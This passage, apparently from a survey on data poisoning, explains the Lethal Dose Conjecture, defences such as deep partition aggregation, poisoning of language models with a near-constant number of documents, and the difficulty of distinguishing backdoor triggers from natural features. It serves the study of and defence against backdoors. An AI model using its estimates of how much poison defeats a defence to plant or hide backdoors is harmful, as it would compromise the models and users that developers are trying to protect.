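For targeted harm, a limit that concerns the prediction on a single input would be more suitable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose one in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning algorithm can predict the right label for a given input with reasonable confidence. They conjecture that, in a training set of size N, an adversary needs to insert or remove only about N/n examples to reduce any defence's chance of a correct prediction on that input to that of a random guess.

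Intuitively, a random sample of n examples from such a dataset will contain about one poison example, so if learning the task takes n examples, no one can reliably draw that many without including poison. In a dataset of a million, the limit would be about 1,000 poison examples for a prediction that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, and about 100 for one that takes 10,000.

This matches the spam example. The address appears in one clean email in 10,000, so a learner needs about 10,000 emails to see it once, and N/n is 100, the number of poisoned emails that made the right label impossible to determine.

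Wang and colleagues prove versions of the conjecture for simplified problems. In one, m inputs are equally common and their labels are unrelated, so a learner can only memorize them. Learning a label takes about m clean examples, and poisoning about 1/m of the data defeats any defence. In another, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. Here the number of clean examples needed is about k, and the fraction of data to poison is about 1/k.

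Their third problem has k classes, each a Gaussian with identity covariance. They prove that learning takes at least about k/Δ clean examples and that poisoning a share of about Δ/k of the data is enough for the attack to succeed. To define Δ, take the difference between the targeted input's distances to the two nearest class centres. Δ is the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose centres are that far apart.

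In the Gaussian problem, however, k/Δ is only a lower bound on the number of clean examples needed, and a direct calculation suggests that the conjectured rule can fail. Suppose there are two classes in one dimension, and the input is closer to one centre than to the other by 0.01 standard deviations. Determining which centre is closer takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, clean examples. In a dataset of a million, about 100 poison examples should be enough to defeat any defence under this rule. But it takes about 4,000 to defeat a defence that compares the class medians. The discrepancy grows as the difference in distance shrinks, so no constant factor can account for it.

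The conjectured rule appears to work best when the possible clean distributions differ only on rare inputs, so it is more plausible for targeted attacks on those inputs than as a general law. A learner needs about 1/τ clean examples to tell apart two distributions that are τ apart in TV because they disagree about an input with frequency τ. It can need about 1/τ² if they are τ apart because they differ slightly everywhere. In either case, an adversary that can insert and remove examples needs to change a fraction of the examples of order τ.

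Deep partition aggregation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, comes close to the conjectured limit. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so a poison example can affect only one model. If each part has just enough examples to learn from, there are about N/n models, and the attacker has to corrupt a constant fraction of them. Wang and colleagues improved this defence by helping the individual models learn from less data. Better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, roughly doubled the number of poison examples the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a dataset of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

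The conjecture allows the tolerable number of poison examples to grow with the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number was enough to poison language models. The two are compatible because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and the language models had none. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens of the largest model among 501 models, 250 poison documents could affect at most 250 of them, and the other models would win any vote on which they all agreed. But each model would train on only about half a billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what the 600-million-parameter model used. The developer would also need a way for models to vote on free text.

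### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions. For example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset. The altered pictures still looked fairly realistic and kept their correct labels. A model trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat.

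Some triggers work without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an unpoisoned model label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes the label "deer" more likely. A method that flags every small pattern with a strong influence on the label would flag these too.

The two-distribution argument makes this precise. The dataset is the same whether an adversary added the cats in hats or the clean data always contained them.

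Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. The spectral methods assume that poison separates from clean data in the learned features. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on the poison makes the model less accurate on clean data. Deep partition aggregation assumes that features that appear in many examples are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this last assumption unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features appear in only a few examples.

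They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 models for each attack, usually on random halves of the training set, and measured how each example affected the predictions for every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the data.

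The method worked on all eight attacks. Accuracy on triggered images came within about one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, which fell by one to four points. In one attack, the assumption failed at first because the dataset had so many poison examples that half of them were enough to install the backdoor, so adding another made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets solved this. The method trains too many models to be practical for large networks.

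If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method may remove examples of that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that such a feature would itself make a more effective backdoor, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. But removing examples of a natural feature can make the model less accurate, because the pictures that let an attacker force the label "tennis ball" also teach the model to recognize tennis balls.
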